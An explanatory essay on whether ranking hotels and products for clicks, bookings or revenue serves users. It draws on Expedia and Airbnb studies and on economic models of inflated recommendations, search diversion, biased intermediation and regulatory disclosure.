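Companies keep using clicks because purchases are rare and slow. An Airbnb home can take at most 365 bookings a year, and most take far fewer, but any number of people can look at it. Tan, Tang and colleagues (2023) report in *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* that guests often spend weeks comparing places before they ask to reserve one. Airbnb then has to wait to see whether they cancel. A click arrives within seconds, and a new hotel can collect hundreds before its first guest checks in.

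Clicks carry some information about preferences. The positive correlation at Expedia is one sign of this, and the order of clicks is another. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) finds that travellers are more likely to book the hotels they open earlier, which fits the idea that people open the most promising options first. *Consumer search* (Honka, Seiler and Ursu, 2024), a review of research on behaviour before purchase, treats click records as an additional source of information about what consumers want. A traveller who opens five hotels near the station and books none of them has still revealed something about where they want to stay.

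More clicks stop helping after a while. At Digitec Galaxus, the click model stopped improving with more data sooner than the other models did, and earlier tests there had also found no benefit from adding clicks. But a small shop with only a few hundred orders may have little besides clicks to learn from.

A platform can also use clicks without making them the goal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb*, describe a system that suggests search filters, such as "free parking" or "allows pets". It scores each filter by

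P(guest uses the filter) × [P(booking with the filter) − P(booking with no filter)]

Suppose 20% of guests would use one filter, and it would raise their chance of booking from 5% to 5.5%. Another filter would be used by 5% of guests and would raise their chance from 5% to 9%. Multiplying usage by the increase gives scores of 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, so the less popular filter ranks higher. In live tests the system increased bookings. Li and colleagues write that raising engagement without raising bookings would make Airbnb's search worse.

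Clicks are also essential for finding the hotels that users underrate. Bookings alone don't show whether people opened a hotel's page and rejected it or never opened it, and the two cases call for opposite treatment. Compiani and colleagues could tell them apart only because Expedia had recorded both clicks and bookings.

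## Ranking hotels for bookings, revenue or traveller benefit

In the earlier example, Hotel D earned the booking site the most, with a £50 commission, but did little for travellers. The second premise in the case for engagement is that the platform earns most when users gain most, which implies that such hotels are unusual. If that premise is right, a site can rank hotels for revenue, or simply for bookings, and travellers will do about as well as if it had ranked for their benefit.

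Researchers have tested this three times with the same Expedia records and reached different answers, mostly because they disagree about whether travellers ever see the hotels further down the list.

### What a higher place does for a hotel

Expedia released the search records from November 2012 to June 2013 for a public data science competition. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2021, last revised March 2026) uses 166,039 of these searches. Expedia had put the hotels in random order in about 30% of them. Other researchers clean the records differently, so their counts differ.

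The random order lets researchers measure position effects, the extra clicks or sales that an item gains from a higher position. Expedia's normal pages tend to show better hotels near the top. On the shuffled pages, every position gets equally good hotels on average, so any difference in average clicks or bookings between positions must come from the position itself. Kaye (2023), in *The Personalization Paradox*, finds that clicks and bookings still cluster near the top of the shuffled pages.

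Shuffling the hotels does not show why people favour the top ones. Users did not know the order was random, so some may have opened the first hotel because they trusted Expedia's judgement. That trust would have been reasonable, since Kaye finds that higher-ranked hotels on the normal pages tended to have better locations, which users could only check fully after clicking. Raluca Ursu concludes in *The Power of Rankings* that a higher position makes a hotel easier to reach but does not change what people expect of it. Kaye finds evidence for both explanations.

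Greminger uses the shuffled searches to estimate how much each hotel gains from moving up by one place:

position effect = γ + x′θ

Here γ is the part of the effect that all hotels share, x is a list of the hotel's features, such as its price and stars, and θ is how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the effect. On average, moving up one place raises the chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and the chance of a booking by 0.008 points. Users open only 4.39% of the hotels they are shown and book 0.27%, so moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top, 13 places up, raises its chance of a click by about 40% of the average click rate and its chance of a booking by 38% of the average booking rate.

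Some hotels gain much more than others from moving up the ranking, and those that are good value gain most. If two hotels differ only in price, the cheaper one gains more. The booking effect is 0.013 points per place for a hotel cheaper than 90% of the others, and about 0.0025 points for one more expensive than 90% of them. Hotels that are popular wherever they appear also gain more. Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014), in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, found with data from the travel site Travelocity that a low place harms higher-class hotels more. That is compatible with Greminger's estimates, in which more stars increase the effect of position and a higher price reduces it.

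These differences determine whether a site must choose between revenue and bookings. In an invented example, 10,000 people visit a site that lists two hotels, the Budget at £100 and the Grand at £180. The Budget gets 60 bookings when ranked first and 50 when ranked tenth. The Grand gets 30 when ranked first and 26 when ranked tenth.

| Hotel in first place | Hotel in tenth place | Total bookings | Total spent |
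|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (60 bookings) | Grand (26 bookings) | 86 | £10,680 |
| Grand (30 bookings) | Budget (50 bookings) | 80 | £10,400 |

A site that takes the same percentage of every booking earns more with the Budget on top, even though the Grand costs nearly twice as much. To maximise revenue, it should give the better place to the hotel with the larger value of

price × extra bookings gained from the better place

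This is £1,000 for the Budget and £720 for the Grand.

Now suppose a researcher predicts that the Budget would get 55 bookings in tenth place, when it would actually get 50. Putting the Grand on top would then appear to bring in £10,900, which is more than £10,680, although it would still produce one booking fewer. The researcher would report a conflict between revenue and bookings that does not exist.

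### If travellers can see the whole list

Ursu and, later, Compiani and colleagues use versions of Weitzman's theory of search, in which users see the price, stars and review score of every hotel on the page at no cost. Position matters only because a hotel further down takes more effort to open. Eisfeld (2023), in *How Do Online Product Rankings Influence Sellers’ Pricing Behavior?*, gives the formula that Ursu uses for this effort:

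cost of opening a hotel in place r = exp(k + γr)

In this formula, k sets the general level of the cost and γ sets how quickly it rises down the page. One of Ursu's estimates of γ is 0.0044, which makes the cost of opening the thirtieth hotel about 14% higher than that of opening the first. Ursu's average position effect is equivalent to $1.92. Earlier researchers, who did not have randomly ordered results, found larger effects, probably in part because they attributed some of the hotels' appeal to their positions.

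Ursu then simulates a ranking that puts the hotels with the highest estimated utility first, and concludes that it would benefit both travellers and the site. But according to Greminger's summary of Ursu's estimates for four destinations, revenue rises substantially in one, falls slightly in two and falls substantially in the fourth. A ranking that helps travellers can therefore reduce the site's revenue.

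Compiani and colleagues use the model with separate search and utility indices. They show that a site maximising immediate revenue should favour high-margin hotels, which may not be the underrated ones that travellers would gain most from seeing. Greminger reports that the revenue-maximising ranking in their study makes travellers substantially worse off.

The surplus-maximising ranking nevertheless beats Expedia's own order on both surplus and revenue. This shows only that Expedia's order left room for improvement, which isn't enough to support the second premise. Suppose Expedia's order earns the site £100 and gives travellers £50 of surplus, a ranking designed for travellers would earn £103 and give them £60, and a ranking designed for revenue would earn £110 and give them £40. The site could then help travellers and earn more than it does now, but it would earn the most from a ranking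 that leaves them worse off.

### If travellers have to scroll

In Greminger's model, users start with only the top of the list. At each step they can scroll to reveal another hotel, open the page of a hotel they have already seen, or stop and either book a hotel they have opened or leave. Each possible action has a value, and users take whichever action has the highest. The value of scrolling falls as they go down the list:

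value of revealing the hotel in place h = 5.773 − 0.130 × log(h)

The numbers are Greminger's estimates, in units of utility. The minus sign means that users expect less from hotels lower down.

Suppose a traveller has opened a hotel worth 60 to them, and scrolling further is worth 55. They book without scrolling, so they never see the next hotel on the list, which would have been worth 95 to them. If they could have seen the whole list, that hotel's price and star rating alone would have persuaded them to make the small extra effort of clicking on it.

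Hotels that people would readily book if they saw them therefore lose the most bookings from a bad position. A hotel that nobody wants loses little, because people would have ignored it at the top too. Greminger proves that the scrolling model produces this pattern whatever the exact costs and tastes. Expedia's shuffled searches show the same pattern.

Greminger estimates that revealing one more hotel costs a traveller about 2 cents, roughly a hundredth of Ursu's $1.92, but the two figures measure different things. If people can see every hotel, only a fairly large cost can explain why they pass over good ones near the bottom. If they can't see them all, a tiny cost is enough to stop them, because the next hotel is unlikely to be the one they book. Users book about one in every 370 hotels that Expedia displays.

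Expedia did not record how far people scrolled, so nobody can check directly which model is right, but the two models predict different booking patterns. If users can see the whole list, they open a low-placed hotel only when it looks good enough to justify the extra effort, so clicks near the bottom should lead to bookings more often than clicks near the top. Ursu found instead that position affects which hotels people open, but not how likely they are to book a hotel once they have opened it.

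Greminger fitted both kinds of model to 11,467 searches with shuffled results in 50 destinations. The whole-list model better reproduced how clicks decline further down the page, but it underestimated the decline in bookings and almost entirely missed how that decline differs between cheap and expensive hotels. The scrolling model reproduced both booking patterns well.

Bookings matter more than clicks because the site earns its commission on them. Like the researcher who expected the Budget to get 55 bookings in tenth place, the whole-list model underestimates what the site loses by moving a cheap, attractive hotel down. It therefore overestimates how much the site can earn by putting an expensive one on top. Greminger also considers other differences between the studies, such as whether they count search costs when measuring travellers' welfare, and finds them too small to explain the disagreement.

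### What each ranking achieves

Greminger uses the scrolling model to compare a ranking designed for travellers with one designed for revenue. The traveller ranking scores each hotel by how much a user would gain, on average, from having it revealed. To score well, a hotel must be both good and likely to be opened. On lists short enough to check, this ranking also comes within 1% of the highest possible number of bookings, so Greminger uses it to maximise bookings too.

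The revenue ranking starts from the traveller ranking and works from the bottom up. A computer tries each hotel in last place and keeps the one that leaves total revenue highest. It then fills the second-last place in the same way, and continues to the top. This method works because demand for a hotel depends on which hotels are above it but not on their order. It needs 190 comparisons for a list of 20 hotels, while checking every order would take quintillions. With five hotels, where a full check is possible, the method falls 0.62% short of the maximum revenue.

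The table gives the simulated results, each compared with a random order.

| Outcome | Expedia's own order | Ranking for travellers | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.40% | +5.88% | +10.54% |
| Number of bookings | +1.83% | +12.09% | +9.78% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | −5.54% | +0.70% |
| Gain per user | $0.02 | $0.11 | $0.08 |
| Gain per user who books | $2.15 | $12.20 | $9.30 |

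The revenue ranking gives travellers about three quarters of the benefit they would get from the ranking designed for them. It hardly raises the average price and earns most of its extra revenue by helping more people find a hotel they want to book. The gains per user are small because most users book nothing.

The second premise is still false. Switching from the traveller ranking to the revenue ranking would earn the site about 4% more and cost each person who books $2.90, so a company that cares only about money would make the switch. But the premise is a decent approximation in this model, and a much better one than Compiani and colleagues' results suggest.

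The comparison with Expedia's own order is less reliable because Greminger designed the new rankings for the same simulated travellers who then judge them, while Expedia designed its order for real ones. Comparing the two new rankings with each other is fairer, since both have this advantage. Ghose and colleagues provide some support from outside the simulations. They combined their Travelocity data with randomised experiments on a hotel search engine and found that ranking by consumer utility can significantly increase revenue.

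Two of Greminger's assumptions make agreement between the site and its users more likely. The first is that the site takes the same percentage of every booking. Suppose instead that the Budget pays 15% and the Grand pays 25%. The site then earns £2,070 with the Budget on top and £2,100 with the Grand on top, so it earns more by putting the more expensive hotel first, even though this brings fewer bookings. Real commissions vary. Eisfeld cites industry reports of rates between 10% and 25%, and the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found that hotels commonly pay extra commission for a higher place, which strongly influences the default order. Larger and more expensive hotels were more likely to pay it. Greminger's second assumption is that there are no sponsored places.

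The other assumption is that travellers have the same tastes apart from chance variation. Under this assumption, a hotel that more people book is usually also worth more to the average traveller. This leaves little room for a place like hotel C in the earlier example, which attracts few people but is worth a great deal to them. Greminger suggests that a site wanting to help travellers could maximise bookings instead of welfare, since it can only count bookings. That is sensible advice for ordinary hotels, but the assumption of similar tastes makes it more likely to work in the model.

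### Where the dollar figures come from

All three studies infer what hotels are worth from what people chose. In Greminger's estimates, adding $100 to the nightly price lowers a hotel's utility by 0.348 and an extra star raises it by 0.155, so a star is worth about $45 a night. By the same calculation, being on promotion is worth about $47, on top of any reduction in the price.

Promotions had little effect on bookings in Compiani and colleagues' estimates, so their value is doubtful. Some include real extras, such as free cancellation, but others may do little more than add a brightly coloured label. If the label only attracts attention, Greminger's calculation will still count that attention as a benefit to the traveller.

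Prices are uncertain too. Travellers often pay more than the price on the results page because of taxes, fees and upgrades. Kaye estimates that the final price was typically 18% higher in the largest market in the Expedia data. Expedia recorded the final price only when someone booked, so researchers have to guess what the other hotels would have cost.

A more serious gap is that the records stop at the booking, so the $12.20 is a gain in the benefit travellers expected when they booked. The estimated benefit could therefore rise if a ranking became better at selling rooms that disappoint them.

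The records are also more than thirteen years old. The scrolling model may still fit Expedia's site fairly well, since Greminger notes that the site still reveals hotels one at a time. But the estimates of travellers' tastes and of how Expedia's own ranking performs may no longer apply.

### When hotels change their prices

The three studies keep prices fixed when they reorder the list. But hotels on Expedia set their own prices, and they have reason to change them when a new ranking brings different customers.

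Kaye illustrates the problem with an Elvis-themed hotel that charges everyone the same price. To use invented numbers, suppose the site shows the hotel to 100 people. Ten are Elvis fans who would pay up to $200, 30 are other travellers who would pay up to $120, and the rest aren't interested. If filling a room costs the hotel nothing, it charges $120, which brings in $4,800, instead of $200, which would bring in $2,000. Each fan then pays $80 less than the most they would have paid.

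The site then personalises its ranking, so the 100 people now include 40 fans and 20 travellers who would pay at most $120. The hotel would take $7,200 at the old price of $120 but $8,000 at $200, so it raises its price to $200. Four times as many fans now find the hotel they like best, but none of them benefits, because $200 is the most they would pay.

To estimate the overall effect, Kaye built a model of Expedia's largest market, with more than 700 competing hotels. The personalised rankings come from machine-learning systems trained on the shuffled searches. The simplest system uses only the hotels' features. The others add, in turn, the details of the search, the user's location and the time of the search, and the prices and star ratings of the user's past bookings. In each simulation, the site changes its ranking, hotels adjust their prices, and then travellers update their beliefs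 about what the ranking means.

If prices stay fixed, personalisation raises consumer surplus by 2.3% of total booking revenue, which would have been about $0.9 billion across Expedia's bookings in 2013. Once hotels adjust their prices, the most personalised ranking lowers consumer surplus by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotels sell 4.5% fewer rooms but their profits rise by 4.9%, and travellers lose almost twice as much as hotels gain.

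Total booking revenue barely changes in this simulation, so a site that takes a fixed share of it would earn about the same while its users became considerably worse off. This is a more serious problem for the second premise than the 4% difference in Greminger's results, because the site could not detect the harm from its income.

Eisfeld finds that Expedia's ranking helps to keep prices down. The evidence comes from daily Expedia searches in February and March 2019 covering more than 2,800 hotels in Paris. When a hotel raised its price by one euro, it dropped one to four places in the ranking. This effect is hard to measure because hotels charge more when demand is high, and Expedia might promote them at the same time. Eisfeld therefore looked at price changes that could be predicted from the prices of neighbouring hotels, nearby Airbnb homes or other hotels in the same chain.

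A simplified version of Eisfeld's pricing formula shows why the ranking matters to hotels:

price = cost + s / (d + v)

In this formula, s is the number of bookings, d is the number the hotel would lose directly by charging £1 more, and v is the number it would lose because the higher price pushes it down the list. A ranking that penalises high prices makes v larger, which reduces the amount a hotel charges above its costs.

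Eisfeld simulated what would happen if a hotel's price stopped affecting its position. Prices rose by €1.89 on average, which is small compared with the sample's average price of about €218, though 7% of hotels raised theirs by more than €10. The simulation keeps the hotels in the same order and only removes their incentive to cut prices to get a better position, although Eisfeld describes the result as a comparison with a random ranking. It also combines the 2019 prices with clicks from 2009 and Ursu's estimates of search costs. The model implies that 63% of the hotel listings get no bookings and have no markup, which is implausible, so the €1.89 is at best a rough estimate.

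Eisfeld and Kaye can both be right because they compare different rankings. Eisfeld asks what happens if Expedia stops penalising high prices, while Kaye asks what happens if it starts showing each hotel to the people who like it most. These changes affect different parts of the pricing formula. Suppose a hotel has 20 bookings in each of the following cases.

| Ranking | Lost directly per £1 (d) | Lost through a worse place (v) | Amount added to cost |
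|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores price | 0.5 | 0 | £40 |
| Penalises high prices | 0.5 | 0.125 | £32 |
| Penalises high prices and is personalised | 0.3 | 0.125 | £47 |

Penalising high prices cuts the markup from £40 to £32. Personalisation then raises it to £47, because the site shows the hotel to people who particularly like it, and they are less likely to leave when it charges more. This can happen even while the site ranks expensive hotels lower.

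A personalised ranking does not have to raise prices. Kaye points out in a talk on the same research that a site can place close substitutes side by side. If an Elvis fan sees two Elvis-themed hotels together, each hotel has a reason to undercut the other. But showing them together also makes a booking less likely, which is a drawback for the site.

The pressure to cut prices on a booking site can also discourage cheaper offers elsewhere. ZEW's *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites* reports that when a hotel charges less on its own website or a competing platform, the two booking sites studied rank it lower in their recommended results. A hotel that wants a good position may therefore not offer a discount to people who book directly. Eisfeld's simulation covers only prices on Expedia, so it can't capture this cost to travellers.

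The usual way to test a new ranking would probably miss the price increases that Kaye predicts. Platforms normally show the new version to some users and the old one to others, then compare what the two groups do. But a hotel charges both groups the same price, and it has little reason to change that price if only a few of its customers see the new ranking. The test could correctly show that travellers benefit, and the platform could adopt the ranking for everyone. Hotels would then raise their prices, and no users would be left on the old ranking for comparison.

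## Why a profitable recommendation can be a poor match

Greminger found only a modest conflict between raising revenue and benefiting travellers, but assumed that the site takes the same percentage of every booking and sells no sponsored places. Many real platforms charge some sellers more than others, sell adverts among their results or sell their own products. Each of these practices gives the platform a reason to recommend something that suits the user less well.

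### How money enters the ranking

In the earlier example of the Budget and the Grand, a higher commission rate made it more profitable for the site to put the Grand first, even though this brought fewer bookings. Hotel sites commonly let the money they earn influence their default order, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Principles for businesses offering online accommodation booking services*.

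A platform that sells its own products has a similar reason to favour them. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping site (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019, *A Model of Biased Intermediation*). Authorities disagree about such cases. The US Federal Trade Commission and the High Court of England and Wales had earlier ruled against fining Google for related practices. De Cornière and Taylor also cite a 2013 study by Edelman and Lai, which found that Google's preference for its own content increased traffic to its flight search service.

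*Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report about a subtler change at Amazon. For more than a decade, Amazon's search had mainly shown the most relevant and best-selling listings. In 2018, the company reportedly began to boost items that earned it more money. Such a boost matters most when users hear only one suggestion. Forbes reported in 2018 that, when shopping by voice, 85% of Amazon's customers chose the Amazon product the company recommended.

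These cases are evidence that payments and ownership affect what people see and click. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because a promoted product may also be a good one, and voice shoppers may accept Amazon's suggestion because they like it. To measure the harm, researchers would need to know what the same users would have chosen from an unbiased list and how much they would have liked it. Instead, economists have mostly used models to work out the possible harm.

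### The hotel with firm mattresses

Peitz and Sobolev show that a company may recommend a product to people it doesn't suit, even when those people know the company does this. Their model has two kinds of consumer. Picky consumers care a great deal about whether the product suits them but can't tell until they try it. Flexible consumers value it the same either way.

In an invented example, a hotel has very firm mattresses and 1,000 possible guests. Half are picky because they have bad backs. The mattress suits 30% of the picky guests, who value the room at £100. The other 70% sleep badly and value the room at nothing. The 500 flexible guests sleep well anywhere and value the room at £60. Each stay costs the hotel £40. For now, one company owns both the hotel and the booking site, and it can predict from its data which guests the mattress will suit.

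If the company recommends the hotel only to the 150 picky guests it suits and charges everyone £60, it sells 650 rooms at a profit of £20 each. But those 150 guests would have paid up to £100, so the company can make its recommendation less reliable without losing them. It recommends the hotel to 100 of the 350 badly matched guests too, which is two sevenths of them. A picky guest who gets a recommendation now expects the room to be worth

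(150 × £100 + 100 × £0) / 250 = £60

This equals the price, so all 250 book, and 40% of them sleep badly. The company has sold 100 more rooms without cutting its price. Peitz and Sobolev call these inflated recommendations.

The company could also use honest recommendations to charge more. It could raise the price on the booking site to £100 for the well-matched picky guests and sell to flexible guests through the hotel's own website. If that website is awkward enough that each guest would pay £10 to avoid using it, the flexible guests will pay £50 there.

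| Strategy | Company's profit | Guests' total gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recommendations, everyone pays £60 | £13,000 | £6,000 | £19,000 |
| Inflated recommendations, everyone pays £60 | £15,000 | £0 | £15,000 |
| Honest recommendations, £100 on the site and £50 direct | £14,000 | £0 | £14,000 |

The company inflates its recommendations because that earns the most. The 150 well-matched picky guests gain £40 each and the 100 badly matched ones lose £60 each, so their total gains and losses are both £6,000 and cancel out. Nobody has tricked these guests, because they know how often the recommendations are wrong. On average, booking is just about as good for them as staying at home.

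The example meets most of the model's conditions. The room costs more to provide than it is worth to a badly matched guest, but less than it is worth to a flexible one. A picky guest who knew nothing about the match would value the room at £30, less than a flexible guest would. With these figures, inflation is also profitable only if fewer than about 555 in every thousand guests are picky. Otherwise, the company earns more by charging the well-matched picky guests £100.

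The one difference is that the mattress suits 30% of picky guests, while in the basic model half of all matches are good. With half, the company would recommend the hotel to two thirds of the badly matched guests instead of two sevenths. The proportion of picky buyers with a bad match would still be 40%, because it depends only on the three values:

(£100 − £60) / (£100 − £0) = 40%

Inflation is profitable because the company has to charge picky and flexible guests the same price on its site. If all 1,000 guests were picky, the company would recommend the hotel only to the 300 it suits and charge them £100. It would also recommend honestly if it could charge picky guests £100 and flexible guests £60, though it would then keep the whole gain for itself.

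### Why banning bad recommendations can backfire

A regulator might require the company to recommend the hotel only to guests it suits. If 200 of the 1,000 guests are picky, the company keeps the price at £60, and the combined gain rises from £18,000 to £19,600. Guests get £2,400 of that, up from nothing.

With 500 picky guests, the ban does more harm than good. The company can no longer earn £15,000 from inflated recommendations, so it picks the more profitable of the two honest strategies, charging £100 on the site and sending flexible guests to the hotel's website. The ban saves £4,000 by preventing 100 bad stays that each wasted £40. But it also puts 500 flexible guests through £10 of hassle each, a loss of £5,000.

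The ban backfires only if we count the company's profit as well as the guests' gains. Peitz and Sobolev find that it never lowers consumer surplus. With 500 picky guests, consumers as a group gain nothing with or without the ban, though under the ban no one pays £60 for a terrible night. Someone who cares only about users therefore has little reason to oppose the ban in this model.

The problem is more common when the hotel and the booking site are separate companies. The site then takes a share of the hotel's profit, but it has to leave enough that the hotel won't sell to flexible guests through its own website. With the figures above, a ban then backfires once about 300 in every thousand guests are picky, compared with 455 when one company owns both. In the model, it doesn't matter whether the site charges a listing fee, a fixed amount per booking or a percentage.

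Capping the site's share doesn't solve the problem either, and it can lead to more inflated recommendations. Suppose 600 of the guests are picky. With honest recommendations and a price of £100, the site keeps the full £10,800 profit on its bookings. Inflated recommendations would bring in £14,000, but the site would have to leave £4,000 for the hotel, because the hotel could earn that much by selling directly to the 400 flexible guests. The site would keep only £10,000, so it prefers to be honest.

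Now suppose a regulator caps the site's share of the profit on its bookings at 80%. Honest recommendations then earn the site only £8,640. Inflated recommendations still earn it £10,000, because its share of the profit on those bookings was already only 71%. The site switches to inflated recommendations, and 40% of the picky guests who book have a bad night.

Combining a ban with a low enough cap fixes some cases where a ban alone backfires, but not the case with 500 picky guests. Peitz and Sobolev show that a regulator could achieve the best possible outcome by allowing useful recommendations only when the hotel charges a particular price, which would be about £55 here. Everyone who books would then gain. But to set that price, the regulator would need to know the hotel's costs and what each group of guests would pay, so this is more useful as a benchmark than as a policy.

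### Sending people to the wrong place first

A platform can recommend a poor match for the simpler reason that it earns money when people look at one. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, study a platform that knows which of two shops each user prefers and decides how often to send users to the other one first. They call this diverting search. Similarly, fashion magazines hide the table of contents among the adverts, and supermarkets put the milk at the back.

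Suppose 1,000 people each value a visit to their favourite shop at 8 points and a visit to the other at 2. Each visit takes between 0 and 10 points of effort, spread evenly across people. If the platform always sends people to their favourite first, the 800 whose effort is below 8 points will use it. Most stop after one visit, but the 200 whose effort is below 2 points go to both shops.

If the platform sends half its users to the wrong shop first, a user who would have stopped after one visit now makes one and a half on average. Using the platform is worthwhile only if

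8 + ½ × 2 − 1.5 × effort > 0

so people whose effort costs more than 6 points stay away. The platform loses 200 users, but visits to the less preferred shop double from 200 to 400. Whether that pays depends on how much the platform earns from each kind of visit.

| Earnings per visit (favourite shop / other shop) | Always favourite first | Half sent to the other shop first |
|---|---|---|
| £3 / £1 | £2,600 | £2,200 |
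| £1 / £1 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| £1 / £3 | £1,400 | £1,800 |

Diversion is profitable here when the platform earns more from the shop people like less. Hagiu and Jullien think this is common, because platforms need popular sellers to attract users and have to offer them good terms, then make their money from less popular ones. A magazine, for example, earns almost nothing from its articles and most of its profit from its adverts. If the effort of visiting a shop varies differently across people, diversion can be profitable even when both visits earn the same. For example, if most people find visits easy, few leave when the platform wastes their time.

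The users who stay are worse off too. Someone who loses 5 points by visiting comes out 3 points ahead on the honest platform but expects to come out only 1.5 ahead on the other.

Diversion can also push prices down. A shop can charge a lot if all its visitors prefer it, but it has to lower its prices to win over lukewarm ones. Hagiu and Jullien find that a platform may divert search partly to make its shops cut their prices, which attracts more people to the platform. In Kaye's Expedia simulations, hotels raised their prices once the site sent them the travellers who liked them most, so a platform that gives everyone their best match isn't necessarily the best one for users.

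### When biased advice does not hurt

De Cornière and Taylor look at a platform that owns one of two competing sellers and sends it some customers who would have been better off with the rival. Whether this hurts consumers depends on how the sellers compete.

If sellers compete on price, the favoured seller can charge more because it has extra customers who will come anyway. Bias then harms consumers by sending more of them to the wrong seller and by making that seller's offer worse. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict" because a seller can offer customers more only by earning less from each of them.

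They call the opposite situation congruence, where a better offer also earns the seller more per customer. Free websites funded by advertising can work this way. Suppose a search engine owns one of two news sites, each with 50,000 readers. Its site could spend £60,000 on better reporting, which would bring in £1 more in advertising per reader. With its current readers, the site would earn only £50,000 more, less than the improvement costs. If the search engine steers 30,000 of the rival's readers to it, the site would earn £80,000 more, and the improvement becomes worthwhile.

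If the improvement is worth £2 to each of the 80,000 readers, they gain £160,000. The 30,000 who are on the wrong site might lose £4 each, or £120,000, which would leave readers as a group £40,000 better off. But the rival might let its own quality slip now that it has only 20,000 readers. If that cost each of them more than £2, the bias would do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and De Cornière and Taylor say only that consumers sometimes benefit.

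In hotel booking, the interests of hotels and guests seem closer to conflict than to alignment. Hotels invest in better rooms, but they can also change their prices on a booking site every day, and a lower price means less profit per guest. This makes commission-based hotel rankings harder to defend than search rankings that favour the search engine's own free news site.

Reducing bias, telling consumers about it, or making the platform divest the seller it owns can help under conflict but not under congruence. Requiring equal prominence for both sellers is ineffective in either case.

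### Would users simply leave?

Defenders of platforms reply, with some justification, that a site that gives bad advice will lose its customers. In the two-shop example, a quarter of the users leave when the platform starts to divert them, and this loss is enough to deter diversion if the platform earns more from favourite shops. One might expect competition to strengthen the effect, since users would have somewhere better to go.

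In *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) compare a monopoly with two competing platforms that each decide how often to show people an advert before the content they came for. They find that platforms divert users less than a monopoly would if they are close substitutes, but if users have strong loyalties, each platform acts like a local monopoly and competition doesn't reduce diversion.

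In between, competition can make things worse. When new users are hard to win from a rival, a platform may profit more by showing its existing users more adverts. A second booking site therefore disciplines the first only if travellers are willing to switch.

If platforms can charge users an access fee, competition no longer affects how much they divert users. These platforms also have less reason to divert users than platforms that can't charge a fee, because better service lets them charge more. Booking sites are usually free for travellers, so they lack this incentive.

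Before choosing a platform, users must also be able to tell how much it will divert them, and the platform must not be able to change this once they have joined. Hagiu and Jullien show that a platform that could change it would divert everyone, because it would already have its users and would gain from every extra advert. They suggest that reviews and word of mouth can keep users informed.

That is plausible for adverts, which people can see, but much less plausible for hotel rankings. A happy guest who never learns about the better hotel across the street has no complaint to pass on. When a stay goes badly, the guest is likely to blame the hotel, and travellers who read a bad review of the hotel learn nothing about the site's ranking.

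A platform may also recommend poor matches even when it considers the customers it could lose in the long run. In *Scarcity by Design*, Sarıtaç, Kaynar and Şahin model a marketplace, such as one for freelancers, that shows customers one supplier at a time and earns a commission on each sale. Customers can buy, wait for a better offer or leave, and both customers and suppliers stay away if joining isn't worth it. The platform takes these choices into account when maximising its long-run revenue.

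A platform can gain by recommending a mixture of only the best and the very worst matches. Customers who know that the next supplier may be terrible are more willing to accept the current one. The best suppliers also face less competition, because the platform shows fewer of them. Both effects let suppliers raise their prices, which increases the platform's commission.

This strategy is profitable when customers are patient and suppliers are plentiful. Patient customers are best able to hold out for a good deal, so the platform gains from making the wait less attractive. Its interests match its customers' only if customers are fairly impatient or suppliers are scarce. In the model, a company can plan for the long run, count every customer it loses and still prefer to give some customers bad recommendations. The model has no rival platform, so it doesn't show that the strategy would survive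 competition.

### What hotel sites must tell travellers

A regulator can require a booking site to tell travellers when money has affected a ranking, if they can't see this for themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into hotel booking sites in October 2017 and began enforcement action in June 2018. According to the CMA's *Online hotel booking*, six sites gave formal undertakings in February 2019, and 25 more had signed up to the same principles by September 2019.

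An earlier CMA study found that consumers typically believe comparison sites are unbiased. During the hotel investigation, the CMA found that some sites never mentioned payments, and others disclosed them without explaining that they could change the order of results. Some put the information in their terms and conditions, or in text that appeared only when the user hovered over part of the page.

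Under the principles, a site that uses commission even just to break ties must explain that its earnings may affect the ranking. The explanation must be in clear, prominent text that is visible without a click, either with the results or at some point between the search and the results. The site can put further details behind a link. If a hotel has paid for a specific position, the site must label the listing and make it look different from the others.

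Other rules protect the order of the results. Sites that sort hotels by price must use the total price, including any compulsory taxes and fees they can calculate. They may not insert sold-out hotels at fixed positions in the results, because this would make rooms seem scarcer than they are. Hotel Management Network's *Hotel practices flagged by the CMA for potential legal breaches* reports that the CMA has been able to penalise companies directly since April 2025.

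A traveller who reads the notice learns that commission may have affected the list, but not which hotels moved up or how far. That could still help a sceptical traveller, who might sort by price or look further down the page. In De Cornière and Taylor's model, transparency can help where sellers compete on price. But we can't tell from the number of sites that signed up whether travellers read the notices or book better hotels because of them.

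Even a perfect notice would not stop inflated recommendations. In the mattress example, picky guests already know that four in ten of those who follow the site's advice will sleep badly, and they still book at £60.

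## Why counting choices misses how much people care

The third premise in the argument for engagement is that engagement measures how strongly people care. A count of bookings doesn't measure this, which is why hotel C ranked below hotel B in the earlier example. The premise matters most when a few people love something that most people don't want, which Greminger's hotel model doesn't cover.

In Besbes and colleagues' model, users always pick the best of the options they see, and no seller pays for better placement. A platform that maximises engagement can still give its users much less than it could.

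### One popular item and one niche item

At each visit, the platform shows the user two items, and the user takes one of them or neither. Popular items are worth a moderate amount to everybody, say 1 unit on average. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. The average value of a niche item across all users is always zero, the same as taking neither item.

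These values vary randomly from visit to visit, because even a keen viewer sometimes wants an early night. The user knows what each option is worth that day and takes the best. Under a standard assumption about the random variation, two items with average values V₁ and V₂ give

chance of a choice = [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)] / [1 + exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)]

expected utility = ln[1 + exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)]

where the 1 represents the outside option. The model then adds up each quantity over all the user's visits:

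engagement = Σ δᵗ × (chance of a choice at visit t)

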